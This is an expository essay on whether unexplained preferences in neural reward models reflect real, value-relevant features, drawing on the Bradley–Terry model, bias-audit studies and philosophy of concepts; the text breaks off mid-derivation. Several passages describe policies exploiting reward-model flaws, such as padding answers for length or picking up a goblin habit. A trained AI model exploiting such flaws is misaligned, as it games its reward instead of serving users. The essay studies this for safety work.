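# Whether unexplained preferences in learned reward models track real features

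## Reward models and what counts as an unexplained preference

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score that predicts how much people would like the response. Companies that train chatbots use reward models in place of human raters, who could not rate all the responses a training run produces. When researchers write that a reward model "prefers" one response to another, they mean only that it gives that response a higher score.

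Many of these preferences are what the developer wanted, such as scoring correct answers above wrong ones. Others are odd, and some of those are unexplained, meaning that they appear each time someone measures them but nobody can say which property of the responses the score depends on. An unexplained preference may reflect something people value but have never put into words. It may also be a by-product of the training data or of the weights training started from.

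### From comparisons to a score

Training a reward model begins with comparisons. A person sees a prompt, x, with two responses and picks the better one, y⁺, over the other, y⁻. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), people find this easier than scoring each response, and their choices are often more reliable.

The collections vary enormously in size. The reward model behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, needed about 33,000 prompts, according to another textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a collection of 40 million pairs, 26 million of them curated. People cannot label all of that many pairs, so the Skywork team also used LLM judges, which are large language models prompted to say which of two responses is better. A preference in the finished reward model may therefore come from a judge's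 habits rather than any person's.

The network starts out as an existing language model, the base model, and keeps what that model had already learned about text. It processes the whole exchange, and a small added layer converts its internal state at the end of the response, a list of several thousand numbers, into the score r(x,y). *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) puts a linear predictor on top of the last hidden layer of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) does much the same with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

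A statistical model from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects scores with choices. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of one item beating another is its share of their combined strength. If the strength of a response is e^r, the chance that a rater prefers y⁺ works out as

P(y⁺ over y⁻) = σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the network's weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means lowering the average of this loss over all pairs:

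loss = −log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)).

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports how ten open reward models scored every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A model with two billion parameters gave "LOVE" 4.562 and "WONDER" 4.031. The difference is 0.531, and σ(0.531) is about 0.63, so under the Bradley–Terry model about 63 raters in 100 would choose "LOVE" over "WONDER". If this were a training pair, the loss would be 0.46 if the rater chose "LOVE" and 0.99 if the rater chose "WONDER", and the larger loss would move the weights further. A score has no meaning on its own because only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding ten to both would leave the probability and the loss unchanged.

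The same model gave "pathologist" −9.250 and "killers" −9.312. By the formula, these scores imply that raters would split 52 to 48 between "pathologist" and "killers" when choosing the greatest thing ever. Few people would expect that result. One-word replies are probably unlike most of the responses the model was trained on.

The loss does not include a rater's reasons. If a property is more common among chosen responses than among rejected ones, the network can lower the loss by scoring it higher, whether the property is accuracy or a turn of phrase. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions fit the same preference data, and that collecting more data of the same kind does not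 fix this.

### Why an odd preference forces a decision

The main use of the score is reinforcement learning. A second language model, the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy towards responses that score well. Training usually maximises the average score minus β times a measure of how far the policy has drifted from its starting point, so a smaller β lets the policy drift further to raise its score. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) also lists uses after training, when a system can generate several answers and return the one with the highest score, or use the score to revise an answer.

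Optimisation can turn a slight preference into a conspicuous habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. The company traced this largely to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the signal tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin" in them, and the habit also spread to responses where the personality was switched off. OpenAI removed the signal.

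Little is lost without goblins, but removing other preferences can do harm. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to the reward, the policy's responses grew shorter as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. A developer who removes an odd preference may also remove something people wanted, or redirect training toward another flaw. If the developer leaves the preference in place, training will keep rewarding the policy for satisfying it. This matters less if the policy never produces the kind of text in question. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) note in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* that a policy may never pick up some of a reward model's preferences for this reason, but that it is hard to predict which ones.

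### Three senses of "real feature"

The question of whether an odd preference tracks a "real feature" has at least three meanings, and the answer for a given preference can depend on the meaning.

A "real feature" may mean an internal feature, which is a direction or unit in the network's activations that responds to some pattern in the input. These are commonly found with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into a reward model and has GPT-4o label each feature from the texts that activate it. One feature responds to calculation and programming, and another to privacy and responsible communication. Finding an internal feature shows that the network responds to a pattern, but not how that response arose or whether it deserves any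 weight.

A tracked property is a property of the response that can be defined without mentioning the score, and that the score depends on because it was associated with what people preferred. "Whatever makes this model's score go up" does not qualify because it is circular. A pattern that moves the score for reasons unrelated to anyone's preferences does not qualify either.

A value-relevant property is a tracked property that the people who supplied the preferences would, on reflection, count for or against a response. "On reflection" matters because a quick choice can differ from a considered one. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a reward model trained on human ratings of how webpages look. The model preferred a page with a stronger layout even though some of its buttons did not work. Layout is value-relevant, but a rater who had tried the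 buttons might well have chosen differently.

Response length shows how the senses of "real feature" differ. Length is real as an internal feature, because a network cannot score by length without carrying some trace of it in its activations. It is also a property that reward models track. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that they often give long responses high scores whether or not the content is helpful. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, in *One Bias After Another*, still found problems with length in five high-quality reward models after years of attempts to fix such problems. The preference probably arose because longer answers tended to contain more of what raters wanted.

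Length is not a value-relevant property, since hardly anyone would defend extra words that add no content. Human votes also support this, though less decisively. *BiasReducer* (2026) assembles 1,000 pairs of responses from a public collection of votes. In each pair, one response was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, but the voter chose the shorter one. We would expect such votes if people did not value length in itself, but also if they valued it slightly and the longer responses had other faults that outweighed it.

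Lamparth and colleagues formalize the distinction. They fix a list of features and call one spurious if the expected true reward does not change with it when the prompt and every other listed feature are held constant. Otherwise, the feature is structurally relevant. A feature's classification therefore depends on what else is on the list. If "amount of useful detail" is missing, length will serve as a proxy for it and be classified as relevant. They also acknowledge that the true reward cannot be observed directly, and that preference data alone cannot fully settle which features cause it.

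### Four accounts of an odd preference

Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to answers that contain the word "roughly". This preference could have arisen in four ways.

| Account | What lies behind the score difference | How it might go with "roughly" |
|---|---|---|
| Value-relevant property | Something that people would stand by as a reason | Raters liked answers that admit when a figure is an estimate |
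| Surface cue | Something that predicted the labels but that people do not value in itself | The better of the two chatbots that wrote the responses happened to use the word a lot |
| Brute preference | The starting weights, or extrapolation, with no support from the labels or from any value-relevant property | The base model already treated the word much like words of approval, and no training pair turned on it |
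| Noise | Nothing stable | The gap appeared on 40 prompts and vanished on the next 400 |

Noise is the first explanation to rule out. A trained reward model returns practically the same score each time it is given the same text, so the noise comes from the choice of prompts and responses, and the remedy is to measure again on new ones. Wang and colleagues did this with 17 candidate preferences that had passed their earlier filters. On unseen prompts, ten met their criteria, which required the reward model to favour the attribute and an LLM judge to disfavour it. The other seven may not have been noise, since a candidate also failed if the judge showed no clear preference.

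Value-relevant properties and surface cues are harder to tell apart because both predicted the labels. In the invented case, one could separate them by having people choose between answers that say "roughly" without estimating anything and answers that admit uncertainty in other words. If the training data contained few such pairs, the reward model also had little evidence for learning the difference.

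Reward models can acquire brute preferences through a documented mechanism, inheritance from the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on two families of base model. Those built on Llama leaned towards words of agency (roughly, achievement and control), those built on Gemma leaned towards words of communion (roughly, closeness and care), and the base models already had the same leanings. However, an inherited preference is not necessarily brute. Base models are trained on a vast amount of human writing, and some of what the reward model inherits may reflect things the raters do value. A preference is brute only if neither the comparisons nor any such value supports it.

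A preference can also have more than one explanation. Half the strength of a reward model's preference for "roughly" might come from honest estimates and half from one chatbot's style, in which case removing the preference entirely and leaving it unchanged would both be mistakes.

### "Unexplained" by whom, and after what search

An unexplained preference is a stable preference for which a specified search has found no description that passes the search's tests. Whether a preference counts as unexplained therefore depends as much on the search as on the reward model.

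In a typical test, a language model rewrites a response to add or remove one attribute, such as a numbered list, while changing as little else as possible. The two versions form a counterfactual pair, and the average score difference over many pairs measures how strongly the reward model favours the attribute. If there is no difference, the proposed description of the preference fails the test.

Whether a preference counts as unexplained depends heavily on who or what proposes the descriptions. In the pipeline of Wang and colleagues, a language model reads sampled responses with their scores and suggests attributes that might account for the high ones. It found preferences the researchers had not anticipated, including one for triple spaces between words. But it found biases in only 7 of the 20 prompt topics they tried, and they conclude that their search was probably not exhaustive. They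 also planted known biases to see whether the language model would suggest them. It did best when some of the sampled responses had the attribute and some did not. If an attribute never occurs in the samples, the language model has no evidence of it.

Whether a preference shows up can also depend on the prompts. Across 512 varied prompts, the reward model that Wang and colleagues studied favoured bold text and none of the other six kinds of formatting they tested. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it strongly favoured lists as well. A search of only the varied prompts would have missed the preference for lists, and someone who came across it in a how-to guide might have found it puzzling.

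Whether a preference counts as unexplained also depends on the researcher's vocabulary. A researcher who describes responses only by "length" and "confidence" can explain only the preferences those words cover. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used 50 response pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B to derive six finer descriptions, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. A preference for numerical uncertainty could look inexplicable to a researcher who had only the word "confidence" to describe it, because such an answer sounds both precise and hesitant.

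Whether a preference counts as unexplained also depends on time and luck. OpenAI first measured the rise in mentions of goblins in November 2025, during a check on verbal tics. The check included such words only because a safety researcher had come across a few and asked for them. Some months later, the company found the reward signal behind the habit by comparing training outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs that did not.

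## What a failed search for an explanation shows

A reward model computes its score from the text, so each of its preferences depends on some property of the text. Suppose a researcher collects 4,000 responses that the model scored unexpectedly high. "Being one of these 4,000 responses" is a property they all share, and anyone can define it without mentioning the score. But it doesn't explain the high scores, because no one can use it to predict how the model will score a new response.

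The score therefore certainly depends on something, even when the search for an explanation fails. A failed search doesn't settle whether that dependence extends to new responses in an orderly way, or whether it exists because of what people preferred. Philosophers have worked on similar problems about human knowledge and concepts, and some of their arguments apply to reward models with small changes.

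### Tracking, and where the dependence came from

Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged reprint from his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, asks what a true belief needs in order to count as knowledge. He adds two conditions to the requirements that a claim p is true and that a person believes it:

- If p were not true, the person would not believe it.
- If p were true, the person would believe it.

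When both hold, the belief "tracks the truth". The latter condition may look redundant, since p is true and the person does believe it, but it also covers situations slightly different from the actual one. Nozick imagines a man floating in a tank while psychologists stimulate his brain and give him the belief that he is floating in a tank. Outside the tank he would not believe this, so his belief meets the condition about falsehood. But the psychologists could just as easily have given him some other belief while he was in the tank, so his belief fails the condition about truth, and he does not know that he is in the tank.

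Philosophers have found counterexamples to this as a definition of knowledge, and several reject the condition about truth. The two conditions are still useful for describing how a score depends on a property. For example, a score tracks the property "admits that a figure is an estimate" if a response without the admission would not receive the extra points, and a response with it would still receive them if the topic and wording were somewhat different. Counterfactual pairs test whether removing the admission loses the points. Testing whether the points persist requires new prompts and new ways of making the admission. A reward model that gives extra points for "roughly" only in recipes does not track the admission of uncertainty, although it may track something narrower.

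Whether a score tracks a property also depends on what other responses are around. Nozick discusses a driver, Henry, who sees a barn and correctly takes it for one. If the region is full of papier-mâché copies, Henry does not know that it is a barn, because he would have believed the same in front of a copy. If the copies are all in another country, he may well know. A reward model that relies on response length can be in a similar position. Among ordinary answers, those with less useful detail are usually shorter, so the model's scores track detail fairly well. Reinforcement learning can then train a policy to pad its answers, so that many long answers contain little useful detail. The scores then no longer track detail, even though the reward model's weights have not changed.

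*Fact-Tracking Belief and the Backward Clock* (2018) explains that the full version of Nozick's test holds constant the person's method of forming beliefs. For a reward model, the "method" could be the finished network or the procedure that produced it. To test the finished network, a researcher changes the response and sees whether the score changes. If the procedure is held constant instead, the researcher imagines retraining with raters who have different preferences and asks whether the new network would still favour the property. A brute preference passes the test on the network but fails the one on the procedure, because it would have been there whatever the raters chose.

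For this reason, tracking needs a condition on how the dependence arose. The philosopher Fred Dretske offered one in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). A strip made of two metals bends as the temperature changes, whether or not anyone uses it. Someone building a thermostat wires the strip to the furnace switch because its bending indicates the temperature. Dretske argued that learning can also make this kind of connection, and that an internal state that comes to control behaviour because it indicated something thereby acquires the function of indicating it.

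An internal feature of a reward model meets Dretske's condition if training gave it influence on the score because it correlated with the raters' choices. If that influence came from the base model and no comparison affected it, the feature resembles the strip in the drawer. The condition distinguishes tracked properties from brute preferences, but it does not distinguish value-relevant properties from surface cues. If answers with more useful detail also tended to be longer in the comparisons, the feature that training strengthened indicated both detail and length.

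### Does a learned ability require a pattern?

An argument from ethics gives some reason to think that a preference must follow a pattern even if nobody can state it. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith made the argument in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) against moral particularism, the view that no set of principles leads from descriptive facts to moral verdicts. They observe that learning more descriptive facts can reverse a verdict repeatedly. For example, breaking a promise seems wrong, then right when we learn that it saved a life, then wrong again when we learn that it led to many more deaths.

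Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, reconstructs an argument by Jackson, Pettit and Smith. People learn a concept from a finite number of examples and then apply it correctly to new cases. Someone who has seen enough games, for instance, can tell whether a new activity is a game. The three philosophers think the best explanation is that the examples have something in common and that the learner has learned to recognize it. This common feature may be enormously complex, and may be a disjunction such as "has F1 or F2 or F3". The philosophers find it incredible that people could apply a word so consistently to things that are "a mess" at the descriptive level.

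A reward model also learns from finitely many examples and then scores new ones. If an unexplained preference helps it predict the choices of new raters on new prompts, the argument supports the existence of a pattern in the responses, and a failed search would show only that the pattern is hard to put into words. But the argument assumes that the model extends its preferences correctly to new cases, which is in doubt when the preference is odd. A network scores any text, so a brute preference will extend to new responses as smoothly as any other. The researcher needs evidence that people's choices agree with the preference on those responses. Even that evidence would not rule out a surface cue, such as the writing style of the better chatbot, because a surface cue is also a pattern.

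Tsu collects several objections to the argument, including Jay Garfield's objection that people could learn a common property only if it were short and clear, in which case someone should have managed to state it. This objection is weaker for reward models, because a network with billions of adjustable weights can learn regularities that no one could fit into a sentence.

Other objections accept the ability but explain it without a common property. Eleanor Rosch's experiments found that people identify robins as birds faster than they identify penguins, which suggests that they compare each case with typical examples. A reward model may likewise score a response by its resemblance to typical well-liked answers, in which case the responses it favours need not share any single attribute. John Horty's work on default reasoning suggests that people learn rules such as "birds fly" together with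 the circumstances in which they fail. A reward model that learned such rules could mislead anyone who averages score differences over counterfactual pairs. If an attribute added 1 point on 60% of prompts and took away 1.5 points on the other 40%, its average effect would be zero, and the test would reject a description that was largely right.

Tsu also points out that people apply the word "jade" consistently to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemical composition. All jade is either jadeite or nephrite, but Tsu considers this too trivial to count as a common shape. Similarly, an odd preference may be two preferences that a researcher has grouped together. A search for one description of both would then fail, but a separate search for each might succeed.

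### Patterns that are visible only to those who share the value

John McDowell gave a reason to expect that some values will resist description. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, reconstructs McDowell's argument from a 1981 paper. McDowell imagines someone observing a close-knit community that has its own conception of some virtue. He doubts that the observer could always learn to predict which new actions the community would count as virtuous without even trying to make sense of what its members admire. The actions might have nothing in common that anyone could state in non-evaluative terms. Philosophers call such a concept "shapeless". Tsu's example is an adult in colourful costume who dances in front of his aged parents. A Chinese observer would recognise this as filial piety, but someone unfamiliar with the culture could watch it several times without seeing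 why the concept applies.

If McDowell is right, raters may share a value that doesn't correspond to any descriptive feature. A search limited to descriptions like "contains a list" or "uses short sentences" would then fail even though the preference reflected that value.

R. M. Hare, by contrast, argued that a hard-bitten person could recognise the qualities people call kind without esteeming them, and could predict what people would call kind in a new case. Blomberg objects that Hare assumes "kind" has a descriptive sense to extrapolate from, which McDowell's thought experiment calls into question. But he also concludes that McDowell's case rests on a contestable intuition about what the observer could do. Simon Blackburn, another of McDowell's opponents, accepts that some concepts, such as "funny" and "gross", have no unifying descriptive feature, but thinks that "cruel" and "courageous"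 do have a descriptive shape.

In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen argues that shapelessness, if it exists, is not unique to values. The things we call pains or beliefs may also have nothing in common that we can state in non-psychological terms. So our being unable to describe something does not show that it is a value. He adds that the most anyone has explicitly claimed is that evaluative concepts are shapeless for all we know. He also distinguishes shapelessness, a claim about what is possible in principle, from a pattern that is merely too complex for language or thought, but a failed search cannot show which of the two we have.

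Both Hare's view and McDowell's are compatible with a reward model predicting raters' choices in new cases. Hare could count such success in his favour, since the model learns from choices and no one explains to it what the raters admire. But a reward model built on a base model trained on human writing hardly starts outside the community, so it is not a clear test of McDowell's thought experiment. Blomberg also reports Jonathan Dancy's argument that connectionist models, which include neural networks, show that it is at least possible for an agent to master a shapeless concept.

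McDowell's claim concerns descriptions in non-evaluative terms, so researchers who also search using words like "tactful" or "condescending" have a better chance of finding a shared value. People can judge whether an edited response has become less tactful even if they cannot define tact.

McDowell's view also suggests a direct reply to the pattern argument, and Tsu develops this reply. The things we apply a concept to may have nothing in common except that competent people respond to them in the same way. If so, the pattern is in the people judging, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith looked for it in the wrong place.

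The pattern behind a reward model's unexplained preference may lie in the raters' judgements or only in the network. If it lies in the raters' judgements, people will tend to favour new responses that the reward model favours, and the preference may well be value-relevant even though nobody can describe it. If it lies only in the network, the responses belong together because of how the base model represents text, and the preference is brute. As Tsu remarks, similarity always presupposes some way of measuring it, so two responses can be close together in a network's activations and have nothing in common that matters to a reader.

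A second, separately built reward model helps to decide between these possibilities. Pettit argues in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following* that when people who learn from one another classify a case differently, they can recognise that at least one of them is not operating properly. Disagreement between two reward models similarly suggests that at least one of them is faulty. Their agreement is informative only if they could easily have disagreed, and that is less likely if they share a base model.

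### What comparisons leave undetermined

The pattern argument assumes that a learner's examples constrain what it does in new cases. The Bradley–Terry loss shows how loose the constraint can be. Take any function c(x) that depends on the prompt alone, and add it to the score:

r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x).

Only score differences enter the loss, so c(x) cancels:

r′(x,y⁺) − r′(x,y⁻) = r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻).

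Adding five points to a reward model's score for every answer to a recipe request would not change its loss, so the labels cannot show whether recipes deserve higher scores than legal advice. A researcher who looks for what the highest-scoring responses across many prompts have in common may spend a long time trying to explain a difference that no rater judged.

*Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) represents items as points in a graph, with a line between any two that someone has compared. The comparisons can determine the items' scores, up to one constant added to all of them, only if the lines connect every point to every other, directly or through other points. If raters compare only responses to the same prompt, the graph has at least as many separate pieces as there are prompts.

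A reward model scores everything with one network, so what it learns from one prompt affects its scores on others. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) warns that the classical theory does not apply directly to such models. *ResponseRank* (2025) argues that the theory is still informative about what they can learn, and that two scores can be meaningfully compared only if similar training comparisons link the items or their features. Shared weights let the network relate recipes to legal advice, but the labels do not determine how it relates them.

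The added term c(x) is usually harmless in reinforcement learning because it gives every response to a prompt the same bonus, so it doesn't favor one response over another. Other added terms can do damage. Let h(x,y) be any quantity that is equal for the two responses in every training pair, such as the number of triple spaces in a dataset that contains none. For any number w, the reward r(x,y) + w·h(x,y) has the same loss on the training data as r(x,y). The labels don't determine w, so it depends on the starting weights and the training algorithm. If w is positive and the policy starts producing triple spaces, training will reward it for them. An audit that checks only a fixed set of responses likewise can't detect a preference for a feature on which those responses don't differ.

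Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study the general form of the problem that Lamparth and colleagues describe, that many rewards fit the same comparisons. They work out which rewards would produce the same observations even if the learner had unlimited data. Their setting is idealised, with a finite environment and raters whose choices follow the assumed formula exactly. Under those assumptions, comparisons between arbitrary fragments of behaviour determine the reward of every possible step. Comparisons between only complete runs from the starting point leave more undetermined, including the reward of any step that no run can reach.

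The paper finds that noisy raters can be more informative than perfect ones. If raters choose the better option more often when the difference in reward is larger, the frequency of their choices reveals the size of that difference, whereas raters who never make a mistake reveal only the order of the options. But this advantage depends on the noise taking the form the formula assumes, and the paper acknowledges that human choices are unlikely to follow it perfectly.

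Skalse and colleagues also consider a reward learned in one setting and used in another. They find that if the two settings lead to very different situations, no guarantee is possible, and the learned reward will mostly depend on the learning algorithm's "inductive bias", its tendency to generalise in one way rather than another. A brute preference can arise in this way even when raters make no mistakes. The one-word replies with strange scores in the previous section may be an example, if they were as far from the training data as they appear.

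Even on responses like the training data, the choices may not reveal what people value. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers raters whose choices depend on the difference in reward, on how much attention they pay to it, and on a default, which is a lean towards one option whatever its reward. The log-odds of choosing A over B are then

β·(v_A − v_B) + η,

where v is the reward, β the attention and η the default. Suppose 73 raters in 100 choose A, which makes the log-odds about 1. One explanation is that A is better by 1, with β = 1 and no default. Another is that B is better by 1, with β = 1 and a default of 2 in favour of A, perhaps because A looks more thorough at a glance. Both fit the choices equally well.

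The paper proves that for any candidate reward, some defaults reproduce the observed choices exactly, so a larger reward model would not help either. To tell whether a property is value-relevant or a surface cue, researchers therefore need other evidence, such as the choices people make after they have had time to check both answers.

### Weighing a failed search

How much a failed search should change anyone's mind depends on how often the search would fail under each account of the preference. By Bayes' rule, the updated probability of each account is its prior probability multiplied by the chance of the observed result if that account were true, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the accounts add up to one.

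The numbers below are invented. Suppose a stable preference has passed the checks for noise, and exactly one of three accounts is correct: the preference is value-relevant, it responds to a surface cue, or it is brute. The search for an explanation fails half the time if the preference is value-relevant, since people may value things they cannot name. It fails less often for surface cues, which tend to be easy to describe, and more often for brute preferences. A second, independently built reward model then turns out to have the same preference.

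| Account | Prior | Chance that the search fails | Probability after the failed search | Chance that the second model shares the preference | Probability after replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-relevant | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.7 | 0.64 |
| Surface cue | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Brute | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

For the value-relevant account, the product is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The products for the other two accounts are 0.08 and 0.18. The three sum to 0.41, so the probability of the value-relevant account after the failed search is 0.15 / 0.41, or about 0.37. After replication, the three products are multiplied again and become 0.105, 0.040 and 0.018.

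The failed search raises the probability that the preference is value-relevant, but only because it makes a surface cue less likely. It raises the probability of a brute preference even more. Anyone who inferred a hidden human value from the failure alone would be choosing the less likely of these two accounts. Finding the same preference in a second model then makes the value-relevant account more likely than the brute one. If the second model had lacked the preference, the probabilities would have been about 0.18 for value-relevant, 0.16 for a surface cue and 0.66 for brute.

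These results depend on the inputs, so the next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. Each cell lists the probabilities for value-relevant, surface cue and brute, in that order.

| Changed assumption | After the failed search | After replication |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37, 0.20, 0.44 | 0.64, 0.25, 0.11 |
| A weak search, which fails with chances 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 | 0.31, 0.37, 0.33 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.08 |
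| The search misses value-relevant properties as rarely as surface cues (0.2) | 0.19, 0.25, 0.56 | 0.42, 0.40, 0.18 |
| Priors of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.12, 0.19, 0.70 | 0.33, 0.38, 0.29 |
| Both models learned from the same labels, so a surface cue recurs with chance 0.9 | 0.37, 0.20, 0.44 | 0.54, 0.37, 0.09 |
| Both models share a base model, so a brute preference recurs with chance 0.6 | 0.37, 0.20, 0.44 | 0.42, 0.16, 0.43 |

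The weak search's failure barely changes the prior probabilities of the three accounts, because the search would probably have failed whichever one was true. If a search is equally likely to fail under all three, its failure doesn't change those probabilities at all.

The conclusion that the preference tracks something, whether a value or a cue, remains well supported after replication. The combined probability of the two accounts is at least 0.71 in every row except the last, where it is 0.57. A shared base model weakens the conclusion most because it makes a brute preference more likely to appear twice.

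The conclusion that people value the property is much less secure. Its probability after replication ranges from 0.33 to 0.64, and it is more probable than the surface-cue explanation mostly because of the assumption that the search misses value-relevant properties two and a half times as often as cues. McDowell's argument gives some reason to expect such a difference, but does not show how large it is. If both were equally easy to find, the two explanations would be almost equally probable after replication.

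The calculation also treats the accounts as exclusive, so it cannot tell a developer how much of a mixed preference to keep.

Researchers can plant known preferences, as Wang and colleagues did, to estimate how often a search fails. But they can plant only preferences they know how to specify. The search may fail more often on a value nobody has put into words, and researchers can't tell from planted preferences how much more often.

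## Comparing and retraining reward models

The usefulness of checking an odd preference against a second reward model depends on how often reward models agree, and why. To study this, researchers either compare several existing models' scores on the same text, or train new models that differ in one respect, such as the base model or the preference data, and see which preferences change.

### Scoring every one-word answer

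Christian and colleagues, whose search produced the scores for "LOVE" and "pathologist", took nine of their ten reward models from the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard that ranks reward models by how often they pick the better response. The tenth was the highest-placed model with two billion parameters. The search covered every token in each model's vocabulary, where a token is a word or piece of text that the model processes as one unit. Models built on Google's Gemma 2 had about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 had about 128,000. The search therefore included words that researchers might not have thought to test, but it covered only very short answers.

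Two models from the same developer ranked the tokens very differently. The one built on Gemma put "LOVE" first and gave a high score to "sonder", which the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The one built on Llama put "freedom" first. The Gemma-based model's lowest-ranked tokens were mostly slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model's were mostly fragments of code.

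Raw scores are hard to compare between models because their variance was about 12 in one model and less than 0.001 in another. Christian and colleagues therefore compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. All ten models correlated positively with one another, but to very different degrees. Models with similar RewardBench ranks tended to agree, and sharing a base model added slightly to that agreement.

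Common English words also tended to score higher than rare ones. The pattern appeared in all ten models for the question about the "best" thing ever, in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst". Pleasant words are more common in English, so Christian and colleagues adjusted for how positive each word was. The effect then remained in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". The researchers suspect that the base model's tendency to give common words higher probability carries over into the score, which would make this a brute preference. But raters may also prefer plain words to obscure ones, and the analysis did not include any raters' choices that could show which explanation is right.

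Asking for the worst thing is a useful check on what a high score means. Many tokens scored badly on both the "best" and "worst" questions, and a few scored well on both, including "sonder" and the noncommittal "depends". A model that ranked words only by how good the things they name are would have reversed its "best" ranking for "worst". Most of the models also distinguished more sharply between pleasant words than between unpleasant ones on the positive questions, but the average pattern reversed for "worst".

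The check is especially useful for words that name groups of people. Several of these, including "blacks" and "homosexuals", were among the lowest-scoring answers to the "greatest thing" question. Christian and colleagues then used an algorithm that swaps tokens one at a time to find the lowest-scoring answers of two or three tokens. In the small Gemma-based model, "Jews" appeared in such answers for both "greatest" and "worst". A low score on both questions looks like a penalty on the word itself. Christian and colleagues suggest that these words occur disproportionately in unsafe or rejected training examples, much as some hate-speech detectors learned to flag harmless mentions of mosques. If so, the penalty responds to a surface cue, but they did not retrain a model to test this.

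### Comparing the models with people

Reward models can agree with one another and still be wrong about people, so Christian and colleagues turned to an independent source of human rankings, EloEverything. This website shows visitors two items drawn from Wikipedia and asks which they rank higher. They collected about 1.8 million choices by 12,515 users over 7,530 items, then gave the reward models the question "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" with the same items as answers.

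The average τ was 0.29 between a model and the website's users, and 0.55 between two models. Leaving ties aside, this means that two models put 77.5% of pairs in the same order, while a model and the users did so for only 64.5%. Part of this difference is noise in the human ranking, since some items had appeared in as few as six comparisons. But some items show differences too large to put down to noise alone:

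| Item | Rank among EloEverything users | Average rank among the models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Technology | 47.5 | 633.5 |
| Sex | 69.5 | 2,022.5 |
| Black people | about 203 | 6,591 |

The website's users are not the people who labelled the training data, and Christian and colleagues doubt that the users represent the public. The users also saw pictures and answered a vaguer question. Someone might rank the universe first because it is large and contains everything else, without thinking it the greatest thing ever. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that any particular model ranking is mistaken. It is better evidence that reward models share preferences for reasons other than agreement with people, because the models resembled one another more than they resembled this human sample.

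### Preferences inherited from the base model

Most reward models differ in both their base model and their labels, so comparing finished models cannot separate the influence of the two. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* comes closer with its findings on agency and communion. The researchers traced the same preference from the reward models back to the base models, then trained new reward models.

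They began with the same ten reward models and 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They used a dictionary, already compiled by psychologists, of agency words, such as "success", and communion words, such as "friends". On the positive questions, the Llama-based models leaned towards agency and the Gemma-based models towards communion. These leanings reversed on the negative questions. The averages differed by about four-tenths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

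The reversal is evidence that the models respond to what the words mean. Results for a second dictionary, which covers five moral themes, are less clear. Gemma-based models ranked words for loyalty and sanctity higher on both the positive and the negative questions. This looks more like a preference for the words themselves than a judgement about loyalty or sanctity.

The preference for agency or communion was also a matter of degree. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models.

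The researchers found the same leanings in the base models by measuring the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to each of 82 nouns as the next word after the question. The leanings appeared both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in those that had only been pretrained.

They also turned the difference between two language models into a reward. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift has a known mathematical solution, and solving it backwards gives the reward that would turn one language model, π₁, into another, π₂:

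r(x,y) = β·log(π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)) + c(x).

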